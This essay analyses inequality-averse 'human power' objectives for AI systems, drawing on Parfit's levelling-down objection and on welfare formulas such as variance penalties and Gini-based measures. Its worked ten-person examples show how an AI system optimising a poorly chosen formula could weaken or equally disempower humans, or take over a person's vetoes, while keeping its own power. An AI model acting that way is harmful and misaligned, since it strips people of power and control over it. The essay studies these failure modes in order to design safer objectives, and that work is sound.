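# Levelling down and equal disempowerment when AI systems are told to avoid unequal human power

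## Human power, inequality aversion and two ways to satisfy it badly

Some researchers in AI safety use "human power" to mean the range of goals a person could attain if they chose to. Several groups have proposed AI systems that aim to increase the power of the people around them, rather than work out what those people want and deliver it. Some of these proposals add an aversion to inequality, so that the system does not empower a few people while the rest lose power. The resulting inequality-averse power objective scores a state of the world higher when human power is more equally spread, other things being equal.

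However, an AI system can make the distribution of human power more equal by helping the weak, weakening the strong, or weakening everybody. In the last two cases, much power may stay with the AI system, and a measure of human power does not count it.

### Why an AI system might pursue human power

An assistant that helps with a particular goal has to know the goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) showed how this can go wrong in a small simulated grid, where a person stood at the centre with heavy blocks on all four sides. An agent could move the blocks but could not see where the person wanted to go. When the agent had two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person reached the goal in every trial. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the agent's list, and to 50% when the agent treated every square as a possible goal. In the failed trials, the agent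 was mistaken or unsure about the goal and had pushed a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no new evidence, and the two stayed there until time ran out.

An agent that tried only to increase the number of different states the person could bring about never got stuck like this. The person succeeded every time, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 with the well-informed guesser. So ignoring the goal slows the person down somewhat when the agent would have guessed right, and helps a lot when it would have guessed wrong. Bad guesses seem likely outside a grid. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people act against their own stated goals, don't always know what their goals are, and change them.

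Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go furthest in this direction. Their AI system forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, a model of which actions lead to which states, and a list of goals that a person might conceivably have. The list reintroduces some arbitrariness, because a goal that appears on it in many slight variants counts many times. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and sketch a way to derive the list from the world model.

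The safety motive is to keep people in control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) starts from the known worries that optimal agents tend to acquire power whatever their final objective, and that people can lose control through many small, unremarkable transfers to machines. A system that scores states by how much people can still attain has a reason to avoid both.

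Control can also concentrate in a few human hands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, describes how surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decisions could give a small number of organisations disproportionate authority while the technology does what its operators intend. It cautions that concentration alone does not amount to catastrophe, and that one still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. The worry about concentrated human control is the reason for adding inequality aversion. Whether the resulting objective would be safe is much less clear, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explicitly do not claim that any of the measures they compare is safe.

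### Power in bits

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power as the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of goals that the person can attain. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, because 2 to the power 3 is 8. Each additional bit doubles the number of goals. Someone with zero bits can attain only one goal and so has no choice. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits from independent choices add up, so a person who can choose among eight jobs (3 bits) and, separately, among four towns (2 bits) has 32 combinations, or 5 bits.

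The word "effective" is used because goals that a person might fail to attain count for less. Heitzig and Potham raise the probability of attaining each goal to a power greater than one, and suggest squaring it. A goal the person would reach half the time then counts as a quarter of a goal. Eight such goals count as two certain ones, so the person has 1 bit of power instead of the 3 bits that eight certain goals would give. This reflects the idea that choosing between two sure outcomes is more power than choosing between two coin tosses. The probabilities also allow for human error, so options that people are too confused or too hurried to use add little.

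Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) defines an older measure, also called empowerment, as the largest amount of information, again in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later senses. Later work often uses states of the world instead of what the agent senses. Empowerment therefore depends on how far a person's actions determine later states, whether or not anyone could want those states, whereas human power depends on whether the person could attain the goals they might have.

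Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which empowerment and human power rank two policies in opposite order. A person has four possible goals and three moves. Under the first policy, the AI system lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, on each move, but blocks all four goals. These eight options per move give the person 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second policy, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any of the four goals. This gives about 3.7 bits of empowerment and 2 bits of human power. A system maximising empowerment would choose the first policy.

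### From one person to many

A score for one person's power is not enough when an AI system affects several people, because an assistant that raises its user's power can lower a bystander's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. An AI system meant to look after everyone therefore needs a rule that combines many people's scores, in bits, into a single number, and any such rule involves a judgement about how much each person's power matters.

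Imagine ten people and one AI system. Nine of the people have 3 bits of power each, meaning each can achieve eight goals. The tenth has 20 bits, or about a million goals. The AI system has 30 bits, or about a billion goals, if we measure its power on the same scale and count the outcomes it could bring about whether or not a human directs it to.

The simplest rule is to add up the human bits, which gives 47. Under that rule, an extra bit for the tenth person is worth as much as an extra bit for any of the nine. If the tenth person is the easiest to help, because they already have money, staff and good connections, the system will help only that person. Inequality aversion is meant to correct this by giving more weight to the bits of weaker people.

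The Pigou–Dalton principle, named after the British economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, sets the minimum that such a correction has to achieve. Dalton (1920) wrote about income in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*. If everyone draws the same diminishing satisfaction from income, a transfer from a richer to a poorer person that leaves the average unchanged raises total satisfaction. Economists generally require any index of inequality to register such a transfer. Applied to power, the principle requires the score to rise whenever bits are transferred from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as everybody else's power stays the same and the transfer is too small to make the two change places.

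Suppose the tenth person drops from 20 bits to 18 and one of the nine rises from 3 to 5. An inequality-averse rule must prefer the new state. Simple addition fails this test because the sum is still 47. The principle covers transfers of up to 8.5 bits here, which would leave both people with 11.5.

The choice of unit matters a lot here. With 11.5 bits each, the two people can each attain about 2,900 goals, where one previously had eight and the other a million. If they had split the goals evenly instead of the bits, each would have over half a million, or about 19 bits. A transfer that leaves the total number of bits unchanged can thus eliminate more than 99% of the goals. This result is defensible if what matters is the factor by which a person's options grow, since the weaker person's options grow more than 350-fold. It is hard to accept for anyone who thinks every goal counts equally,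 whoever can attain it. Heitzig and Potham work in bits and adopt the principle as an axiom.

### Two bad solutions

The Pigou–Dalton principle covers only changes that keep total power fixed. In practice power can also disappear, and whether such a loss scores as an improvement depends on the rest of the objective.

The crudest case is an AI system whose only objective is to close the gap between the strongest person and the weakest. In the ten-person example, the gap is 17 bits. The system could close it by raising the nine to 20 bits, which its designers presumably intended. It could also cut the tenth person to 3 bits, or cut all ten to, say, 1 bit.

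| State | Each of the nine | Tenth person | AI system | Gap between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits | 17 bits |
| The nine raised | 20 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits | 0 |
| Tenth person cut | 3 bits | 3 bits | 30 bits | 0 |
| Everyone cut | 1 bit | 1 bit | 30 bits | 0 |

The last three rows get the same score, so the choice between them will depend on which is quickest or most certain. Taking things away from one person is usually easier than giving nine people a million goals each.

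The AI system keeps its 30 bits in every row. At the start it can bring about roughly a thousand times as many outcomes as the tenth person. Once that person is down to 3 bits, the ratio between the AI system and the most powerful human is about 134 million, and once everybody is down to 1 bit it is over 500 million. An objective that people adopted partly out of fear of losing control to machines has removed the only human who came anywhere near the machine. The score does not register this, because it compares people only with each other. (If the AI system used its capacity on request, people could attain more and their own bits would rise. Thirty bits next to ten people with 1 bit each describes a system that mostly does not.)

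Philosophers call the general pattern levelling down. Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, describes it as "merely reducing the better off to the level of the worse off". *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* gives a minimal example, in which two people at levels 2 and 1 end up at 1 and 1. For AI systems, it is useful to distinguish weak from strong levelling down. In the weak form, some people lose and nobody gains, as when the system cuts only the tenth person's power. In the strong form, everyone loses, including the people equality was supposed to help.

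Equal disempowerment is a state in which humans have equal or nearly equal power because all of them have little. Levelling down is a change that, if strong, can produce this state, but either can occur without the other. If nine people have 20 bits and the system cuts a tenth from 25 to 20, it has levelled down but left everyone with about a million goals. Ten people who never had more than 1 bit each are equally disempowered, although nobody took power from them. Cutting the tenth person to 3 bits is a borderline case, since eight goals may or may not count as little power.

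Unlike the crude objective, some inequality-averse objectives favour equality and still increase whenever one person gains power and nobody loses any. The rule that Heitzig and Potham propose has both properties. Which formulas reward weakening people, and which rule it out? What does the Heitzig–Potham measure still permit, particularly when power collects in AI systems, whose power it does not count? How much would it help to set a minimum for each person's power, reward the absolute amount of people's power, or include the power of AI systems in the calculation?

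## The levelling-down objection and whether it applies to power

Most people think it pointless, or worse, to make everyone equal by taking things away from those who have more. Philosophers disagree about why, and about whether equality reached in this way has any value. Their dispute mainly concerns people's welfare, but each position corresponds to an objective that somebody could give to a machine. Some defences of valuing equality work for a person who also values other things, but fail for a machine whose only objective is equality. It is also unclear how far the arguments apply to power, because one person's power may partly be the ability to stop other people from doing things.

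### Parfit's argument

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the levelling-down objection its name. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, aimed it at people who think that inequality is bad in itself, apart from any envy or conflict it causes. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one respect a change for the better, however it comes about.
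3. Inequality can disappear because the better off lose something while nobody gains.
4. So a loss of that kind is in one respect a change for the better.
5. But a change that harms some people and benefits nobody is not better in any respect.

Statements 4 and 5 contradict each other, so anyone who accepts 2, 3 and 5 has to give up 1.

Parfit's main example is that if natural inequalities are bad in themselves, it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even if the blind gained nothing. The objection applies only when the blind gain nothing. In a world where everyone is born as a twin and one twin is always blind, Parfit is inclined to think that surgeons would be justified in moving one eye from each sighted newborn to its sibling, because the blind child would then see. A similar objection applies to people who care about unequal resources but not unequal bodies. On their view,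 it would be in one way better if a natural disaster destroyed everything extra that the better off own, even if nobody else received any of it.

According to statement 5, there is nothing good about the result of blinding people. This is a stronger objection than that blinding them would be wrong, which nearly everybody accepts, including egalitarians. Suppose the tenth person in the earlier example falls from 20 bits of power to 3 while the other nine stay at 3. Someone who thinks unequal power is bad in itself has to accept that this change is good in one respect, which the critic denies.

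One response to the levelling-down objection is to drop statement 1 and object to inequality only where it involves injustice. People who are worse off may then have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be lowered to theirs. Parfit thinks this avoids the objection completely. However, the view may not apply to inequalities that nobody produced, and an AI system acting on it would have to know how each inequality arose.

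### Can an outcome be better if it is better for nobody?

Larry Temkin, an American philosopher who defends equality, attacks statement 5 instead. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traces the statement's appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone in some respect. Temkin thinks this principle is false, although economists and philosophers of many schools rely on it, usually without stating it.

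Temkin's main counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than sinners, in proportion to how they lived. In the second, the saints fare as well as before, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, so the Slogan implies that nothing about it is worse, which most people would find hard to accept. The economist and philosopher John Broome replies that injustice is itself bad for the saints who suffer it, which would save the Slogan. Temkin answers with a version that has no saints. If the only people in the afterlife are mass murderers living in bliss, that still seems unjust, and the injustice can hardly be bad for the murderers. Broome sees no injustice there, because he thinks desert only settles how people should fare relative to each other.

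Ramsay (2005) defends the objection by arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be explained by what they do for people, whereas equality of outcome cannot, so the Slogan excludes less than Temkin feared. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) also defends the objection, but argues that it does not need the Slogan. The objection can rest instead on a distinction between ideals that tie value to individuals in the right way and ideals that do not. Parfit also thought the Slogan weaker than the objection it is supposed to support, and he judged that the objection had great force but was not decisive.

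Temkin's examples seem to show that an outcome can be better even if it is better for nobody. They do not show that levelling down is such a case. Temkin simply accepts statement 4, that a world where everybody is blind is in one respect better than a world where half the people are. He adds a qualification that matters a great deal for an AI system, which is that it would not be better to blind everyone, because equality is not all that matters.

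### When equality is the only value

Most egalitarians are pluralists, who care about both equality and how much people have. Parfit compares three outcomes. In the first, everyone is at 150. In the second, half are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. The first ranks highest if only equality matters and lowest if only the total matters. Most pluralists would rank the first below the second, where a tiny inequality comes with much larger benefits, but above the third.

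Parfit divides pluralists into moderates, who think levelling down always makes things worse overall, and strong egalitarians, who think it sometimes makes things better overall. Moderates have some support for their view, because inequality that grows without hurting anyone grows because the better off have gained, so a large increase in inequality has to come with a large benefit. Some philosophers conclude that moderates escape the objection because their overall verdicts are right. Parfit (2012) disagrees because he thinks a moral theory should also be right about which facts make outcomes better or worse.

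That complaint matters less to an engineer. A machine acts on its overall ranking, so a moderate pluralist machine would not level down, whatever one thinks of its reasons. But if the inequality term is the whole objective, an outcome that is better in that one respect is better overall. As Parfit points out, the principle that inequality is bad does not imply that it is worse for everyone to be equally badly off than equally well off. That is why the gap-closing system in the earlier example gave raising the nine and cutting everyone the same rank.

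Temkin observes that pursuing only justice, utility or freedom would also have terrible implications. This is a fair defence of equality as one ideal among several, but if a machine's objective has only one term, it is a reason to change that objective.

People have built such objectives without meaning to. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that most work on fair algorithms measures fairness only as a gap between groups. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default", since few of the researchers chose it as a moral view. Parity was easier to measure than welfare or need. The paper also cites an extreme example from the philosophical literature, in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink and drown them all unless one goes overboard. Equality alone favours keeping all three aboard.

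Adding a second value helps only if the weights are right. Suppose a system scores each state by the total number of human bits minus a weight times the gap between the strongest and the weakest person. Cutting the tenth person from 20 bits to 3 lowers the total by 17 and closes a gap of 17, so the cut raises the score if the weight is above one. A designer who chooses such a weight has built a strong egalitarian, perhaps by accident. Parfit concedes that pluralists have no principled way to fix the relative importance of their two values and must judge case by case, but a programmer has to choose a number in advance.

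### Conditional equality, priority and sufficiency

An egalitarian could limit when equality has value, rather than claim that other values outweigh it. Temkin describes this view, conditional egalitarianism, without adopting it. He credits the philosophers Shelly Kagan and F. M. Kamm with the underlying idea that a feature can matter in some settings and not in others. Conditional egalitarians hold that equality is valuable in itself in some circumstances but has no value where everyone is blind.

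A machine version might give credit for reducing inequality only if somebody who was worse off gains. This rules out simply cutting the most powerful person down to the others' level, but the condition is easy to meet. The system could raise the nine from 3 bits to 3.01, giving each of them under 1% more attainable goals, and cut the tenth person from 20 bits to 3.01. Because the weaker people have gained, the system would get full credit for closing a 17-bit gap. A designer could prevent this by making the credit proportional to what the weaker people gain, but the credit would then depend only on those gains and no longer on the gap.

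Parfit's own alternative, the priority view, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would struggle just as much if no one were lower down. Likewise, a weak person's gain counts for a lot because of that person's own level, whatever anyone else has. A loss to someone at the top counts for less than a loss to someone at the bottom, but it is always a loss, so levelling down is never an improvement in any respect.

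Heitzig and Potham speak of inequality aversion, but in Parfit's terms their measure gives priority to people with less power rather than treating equality as valuable for its own sake. One of their axioms requires that a person whose power is the same in two states should not affect how those states rank, however much or little power that person has. This is close to a formal statement of Parfit's altitude comparison.

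*Prioritarianism* (2014) reports an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson that the priority view is also open to a levelling-down objection. When the better off lose something, they lose the benefits with the least moral value, so the average value of the remaining benefits rises even though the total falls. A system that maximised average weighted value per unit of power would therefore have a reason to level down, but one that maximised the weighted total would not. This seems a good reason to avoid such averages, but a weak objection to the priority view itself.

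Temkin's complaint is more awkward for anyone worried about concentrated power. On the priority view, any gain in power at the top is an improvement if nobody else loses power. If the tenth person went from 20 bits to 40 and nobody else's power changed, that would be a slight improvement.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, rejects equality because of the levelling-down objection, but also finds fault with priority, which can favour small benefits to people who are already well off over much larger benefits to others. Sufficiency avoids this by asking only whether everyone has enough. Above the threshold, inequality does not matter. If 3 bits is enough, a pure sufficiency view is indifferent between leaving the tenth person at 20 bits and cutting them to 3. Nothing rewards the cut, but nothing counts against it either, so a system might make it whenever doing so was slightly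 convenient. (A floor that a designer adds to an objective with other terms need not share this indifference.)

### Power to do things and power over people

Parfit did not apply his argument to political equality, equality before the law or differences of status, and remarked that the demand for equality is most plausible in those cases. He also noted that being worse off than others may put a person in their power, but treated this as a side effect, irrelevant to whether inequality is bad in itself. That side effect is a large part of the subject when the good being distributed is power.

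Power to do things is the ability to bring about outcomes. Power over people is the ability to affect what somebody else can bring about, for example by vetoing their plans, punishing them or withholding something they need. Someone with a well-equipped workshop has power to do things, while a landlord who may evict tenants at will also has power over people. Human power in bits measures power to do things. Power over people counts indirectly, because it lowers the scores of the people subject to it.

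Parfit's Divided World thought experiment shows the difference between power to do things and power over other people. Half of humanity lives on each side of an ocean that nobody has crossed, and neither half knows that the other exists. One half might be able to do far more than the other, but it has no power over the other. Destroying the stronger half's tools would do nothing for the weaker half, so the levelling-down objection applies to power to do things exactly as it does to welfare.

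Statement 3 assumes that nobody gains from the cut, which needs checking when people share a world. Temkin mentions in a note that blinding the sighted could conceivably help the blind in some cases, and that the objection leaves those cases out. Cases in which a cut helps others are common with power.

Many inequalities of power involve positional goods, which Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define as goods whose absolute value to a person depends on that person's place in the distribution. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, lists their main examples as education, legal representation and political input. A competent lawyer, for instance, is worth less to a client whose opponent has a brilliant one. Brighouse (2004), in *More on Positional Goods*, summarises his and Swift's conclusion that levelling down such goods may make some people better off in absolute terms with respect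 to other goods, and perhaps all things considered. If so, the case for levelling down does not depend on valuing equality at all. *Priority and Position* sets out the argument that concern for each person's absolute well-being is enough to give a reason for equal shares, and Devon Cass describes the same argument as a challenge to defenders of priority and sufficiency.

In voting, people can gain influence simply because someone else loses votes. If nine people have one vote each and a tenth has ten, the tenth person decides every motion and the other nine have no influence. If the tenth person is then cut to one vote, and a motion needs six votes out of ten to pass, each person's vote decides about a quarter of all motions when the others vote at random.

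Tyssedal argues that the general claim is nevertheless false. Ten people compete for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the educational gaps without changing the order leaves the same three people in the jobs. Similarly, a person who goes from twenty votes to ten still wins every time. Reducing everyone to the schooling of the least educated still leaves only three jobs. Employers can no longer use education to decide who gets them, and whatever they use instead may or may not favour those who lost out before. Tyssedal considers the mere possibility of doing better too insubstantial to count as a benefit.

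Knowing that a good is positional does not settle whether cutting it helps anyone, but Heitzig and Potham's measure allows a rough check in the jobs case. If each of the ten can attain eight other goals for certain, and a lottery replaces education in allocating the jobs, each person has a 30% chance of a good job, which counts as 0.09 of a goal after squaring. The seven who previously had no chance gain less than 0.02 bits each, and the three who previously had a job for certain lose about 0.15 bits each. The worse off therefore benefit, but only very slightly, so Tyssedal's verdict on the case looks about right.

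### Recomputing what everyone can attain

In the original ten-person example, the nine had 3 bits each whatever the tenth person did. Suppose instead that part of the tenth person's power is a veto over each of the nine.

Each of the nine now has 32 goals within reach, but attains one only if the tenth person does not block it. The tenth person can permit or block each of the nine separately. These nine yes-or-no choices account for 9 of the tenth person's bits, and the other 11 come from ordinary options that affect nobody else. Across all the goals the tenth person might have, half involve blocking any given individual. Each of the nine therefore attains a chosen goal with probability one half, which is squared, so each goal counts as a quarter. The 32 goals then amount to eight effective goals, or 3 bits, so the starting numbers are the same as before.

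An AI system could now take 9 bits from the tenth person either by abolishing the vetoes or by leaving them in place and reducing the ordinary options from 11 bits to 2.

| State | Each of the nine | Tenth person | Total human bits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 bits | 20 bits | 47 | 17 |
| Vetoes abolished | 5 bits | 11 bits | 56 | 6 |
| Ordinary options cut | 3 bits | 11 bits | 38 | 8 |

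The tenth person loses the same amount whether the vetoes are abolished or the ordinary options are cut. Abolishing the vetoes lets each of the other nine attain all 32 goals for certain, and total human power rises by 9 bits. Cutting the ordinary options helps nobody and is levelling down in the plain sense. A system that subtracted 9 bits from the tenth person's power and left everyone else's figures unchanged would rate the two changes the same.

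This suggests testing whether a cut in someone's power is levelling down by recalculating what every person could attain after the cut, allowing for how people would change their behaviour. If nobody's power has risen, the cut is levelling down and Parfit's objection applies. If some people's power has risen, the verdict depends on how large those gains are compared with the loss and how much the objective favours the weak. The lottery for jobs would raise some people's power, so it is not levelling down, but the gains probably would not outweigh the loss.

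The recalculation has to cover everyone, because some vetoes protect people. If the tenth person were a safety inspector who stopped the nine from flooding one another's land, abolishing the vetoes might leave all ten with less. The recalculation also has to include future effects, since someone with 20 bits of harmless options may later use them to acquire vetoes. This is a reason to worry about very unequal power, but a system that accepted speculative forecasts of domination could justify almost any cut to someone's power.

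Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that other people might have, not the ones they do have, so a veto can lower the nine's scores even if its present holder means well. But their model of human behaviour may include social norms. If it predicts that custom would keep the holder from ever using the veto, whatever the holder's goals, the veto does not lower the nine's scores. Anyone who objects to living at another person's mercy, even when that person never interferes, will think the scores leave something out.

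The calculation should also include the AI system's own behaviour. If the system took over the tenth person's vetoes and blocked the other nine just as often, the nine would still have 3 bits each and the tenth would have 11. The gap between humans would shrink from 17 bits to 8 without anybody gaining, and all ten would be closer to being equally subject to the AI system's rule. Under Heitzig and Potham's definition, the continued blocking still limits the nine people's power, because what a person can attain depends in part on what the AI system does.

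## Which formulas reward weakening people

Once an AI system has worked out how an action would change everyone's power, it needs a formula to turn those figures into a score. Some formulas can give a higher score when people lose power and nobody gains any. A single mathematical property determines whether a formula can do this.

### The monotonicity test

A formula is monotone if the score rises whenever at least one person gains power and nobody loses any. Levelling down is the reverse change, in which at least one person loses power and nobody gains any. It always lowers a monotone formula's score, so only a formula that is not monotone can reward it. *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity* (Amiel and Cowell, 1997) defines monotonicity this way for incomes. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as the most basic requirement on a welfare function,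 a formula that combines many people's scores into one.

A formula can be tested by giving one person slightly more power, keeping everyone else's power fixed, and checking how the score changes. If the score falls, a system using the formula gains by weakening that person. If the score stays the same, the system neither gains nor loses by doing so. The formula is monotone only if the score rises for every person in every possible state. Pure measures of inequality fail this test. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that without a requirement of this kind, giving all users nothing would be as good as giving all of them 100.

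A formula that rewards weak levelling down usually rewards some strong levelling down too. If the score rises when only the strongest person loses power, and the formula has no sudden jumps, the score will still be higher than it was at the start if everybody else also loses a tiny amount. Formulas differ a lot in how much the others can lose before that gain disappears.

The ten-person example gives a quick check of whether a formula is monotone. Nine people have 3 bits and the tenth has 20, so the average is 4.7 bits. Many formulas give a score of 3 when everybody has 3 bits, 2.5 when everybody has 2.5 bits, and so on. If such a formula is monotone, it must score the example above 3, because the example differs from ten people at 3 bits only in the tenth person's extra power. If it scores the example at 2.1 instead, it would give a higher score if all ten people had only 2.2 bits. A formula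 can pass this check and still not be monotone.

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes two common ways of building fairness into an objective. One is to choose a welfare function that is monotone and satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle. The other is to measure inequality separately, for example with the variance or the Gini index, and combine it with the total. The second method doesn't guarantee monotonicity, and it causes most of the failures below.

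### Inequality on its own

The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 26.01 in the example. The Gini index is the average gap between two people divided by twice the average level. It is 0 when everyone is equal and 0.326 here. A designer could also use only the largest gap, 17 bits, or the ratio between the strongest and the weakest, about 6.7.

All of these measures give their best score whenever everyone has equal power, whether that is 20 bits each or a hundredth of a bit. The Gini index is undefined when everyone has exactly zero, because it divides zero by zero, and Amiel and Cowell exclude that case from their definitions. This offers little protection, since a system can still get a perfect score by leaving everyone equally with almost no power. Software that replaces an undefined result with zero would also count universal powerlessness as perfect equality.

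If an AI system halves everybody's bits, the variance falls to a quarter and the largest gap halves, but the Gini index and the ratio stay the same. So a system that minimised variance would gain by weakening everyone in proportion, even though that leaves relative positions unchanged.

A cap on the ratio works as a constraint, so it stops rewarding cuts once the ratio is within the cap. If nobody may have more than twice as many bits as anyone else, the system can raise the nine to 10 bits or cut the tenth person to 6. The cap is harsher if somebody cannot be helped. If one person is in a coma and has zero bits, the system can comply only by leaving everyone with zero bits, because twice zero is zero. A cap on the ratio of attainable goals avoids this, because zero bits still means one goal. With a cap of eight, everyone else could have up to eight goals, or 3 bits.

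Researchers sometimes have good reasons to study pure inequality minimisation, even though it would be a terrible instruction to give an AI system. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a policy that makes agents' expected rewards as equal as possible, but uses it as a benchmark, at one end of a scale for comparing other policies, with maximum total reward at the other end.

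### The average minus a penalty for variance

An obvious remedy is to reward the average and subtract a penalty for spread:

score = average − λ × variance

λ sets how heavily inequality counts. If one person in a group of n gains a small amount e, the average rises by e/n and the variance changes by 2e/n times that person's distance above the average. The score therefore rises only if that distance is less than 1/(2λ) bits. For anyone further above the average, a gain lowers the score and a loss raises it.

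If λ is 0.1, the cut-off is 5 bits above the average, and the tenth person is 15.3 bits above it. The example scores 4.7 − 2.6, or 2.1. If everyone had 2.5 bits, all ten people would have less power than before, but the score would rise to 2.5. The formula therefore rewards strong levelling down even though it includes an absolute term, the average.

If the system could weaken only the tenth person, it would stop short of equality, because the score peaks at about 3.28 when that person has 8.6 bits and falls back to 3 if the cut continues down to 3 bits. With λ at 0.05, the starting state scores 3.40 and the fully levelled one 3, so a designer who tested only those two states would think the formula safe. But cutting the tenth person to about 14 bits would raise the score to 3.56.

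Every positive λ rewards weakening someone in some state. At λ = 0.03, the cut-off is 16.7 bits above the average, and the tenth person is below it at 15.3. If everyone's bits doubled, the tenth person would be 30.6 bits above the average, and the system would have a reason to weaken them. An objective that passes a test today may therefore fail after people become more powerful.

Finance researchers have long known about this problem, because investors use the same formula to trade average return against risk. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004) compare an investment that is equally likely to pay 1, 2, 3 or 4 with one that is equally likely to pay 1, 2, 3 or 5. With λ at 1, the first scores 1.25 and the second 0.56, although the second never pays less. In another example, they raise an asset's payoff from 1.05 to 3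 in only one of five possible situations. An investor following the formula then cuts their holding of the asset from about 2.08 times their wealth to 0.06 times. By the same logic, an AI system could abandon a useful project because it would help one person much more than others.

Černý, Ruf and Schweizer note in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) that an investor can improve the ratio of average gain to spread by giving away part of the largest gain. A repaired formula gives each investment the best score it could reach if the investor gave away any part of the proceeds. Actually giving something away then doesn't raise the score, because the score already includes that benefit.

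For the ten people with λ at 0.1, the repaired formula gives 3.28 whether the tenth person has 8.6, 20 or 40 bits. Cutting the tenth person to 8.6 bits no longer raises the system's score, but it doesn't lower it either. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proves that, in general, the repaired score never falls when a payoff rises but sometimes stays the same.

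### The average and the Gini index

The Gini index behaves better than the variance, provided the penalty is not too large. Consider this formula:

score = average × (1 − λ × Gini)

To see when it rewards a cut, line people up from weakest to strongest. The Gini index depends on the gaps between all pairs. The person in place i is ahead of i − 1 people and behind n − i, so an extra bit for that person widens i − 1 gaps and narrows n − i. The difference is 2i − n − 1. Working this through, the score is a weighted sum of everyone's bits, in which the person in place i has a weight of:

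(1/n) × (1 − λ × (2i − n − 1)/n)

The strongest person has the smallest weight, which is negative only if λ is greater than n/(n − 1). With ten people, this threshold is about 1.11. Since n/(n − 1) is always more than 1, a λ of 1 or less never rewards weakening anyone, for any number of people and any distribution of power. This is a clear advantage over the variance penalty, for which the safe value depends on how far apart people are in power.

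With λ equal to 1, this is the welfare function that the economist Amartya Sen proposed. In the ten-person case, the weights run from 0.19 for the weakest person to 0.01 for the strongest. The example scores 3.17. When the tenth person loses 17 bits and drops to 3, the score falls only to 3, so the formula rules out levelling down by a fairly thin margin. The margin shrinks as the number of people grows. Among a million people, an extra bit for the weakest counts nearly two million times as much as one for the strongest, so a small error in estimating the weak people's power could outweigh an enormous loss at the top.

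With λ = 1.2, the example scores 2.86. Cutting the tenth person to 3 bits raises the score to 3, and reducing everyone to 2.9 bits would also raise it above 2.86.

More generally, designers can choose the weights directly. The generalised Gini welfare function ranks people by how well off they are and gives each position in that ranking a positive weight, with larger weights for those who have less. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the positive weights make the function monotone. Strictly falling weights also make it satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the same function as its standard choice, so an engineer who wants inequality aversion without a reward for levelling down can use an existing function.

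Small changes to a formula can reverse the result. Amiel and Cowell checked whether several published combinations of average income and the Gini index can fall when one person's income rises and nobody else's changes. Dividing the average by 1 + Gini avoids this problem, but multiplying it by (1 − Gini)/(1 + Gini), as John Chipman and Camilo Dagum proposed, does not. With three incomes of 4,500, 4,000 and 3,500, the Chipman–Dagum score is 3,579. Raising the top income to 4,600 lowers the score to 3,572, although nobody has lost anything. In the ten-person example, the same formula gives 2.39, which rises to 2.5 if everyone falls to 2.5 bits.

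Some economists want the score to fall when the richest person gains. In *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, Stark (2025) finds it worrying that any increase in the top income raises Sen's measure, and proposes weighing total income against the stress people feel because others earn more. For two people, a gain at the top lowers the score if stress has more than two thirds of the weight. This is the previous formula, since a weight of two thirds on stress corresponds to λ = 2, or n/(n − 1) for two people.

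Stark also proposes a logarithmic version, which would be much more dangerous as a machine's objective. It subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of total stress. As people become nearly equal, total stress approaches zero, so its logarithm falls without limit and the score rises without limit. An AI system could achieve an arbitrarily high score by making everyone almost equal at 1 bit, however small a weight the designer gave to stress.

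### Equality times productivity

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained an AI planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses in return for coins. The planner's main objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the workers own, and equality is defined as:

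equality = 1 − Gini × n/(n − 1)

The factor n/(n − 1) scales equality so that it is exactly 0 when one worker owns everything and 1 when all workers own the same amount. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) keep this definition in a later paper with the same main title.

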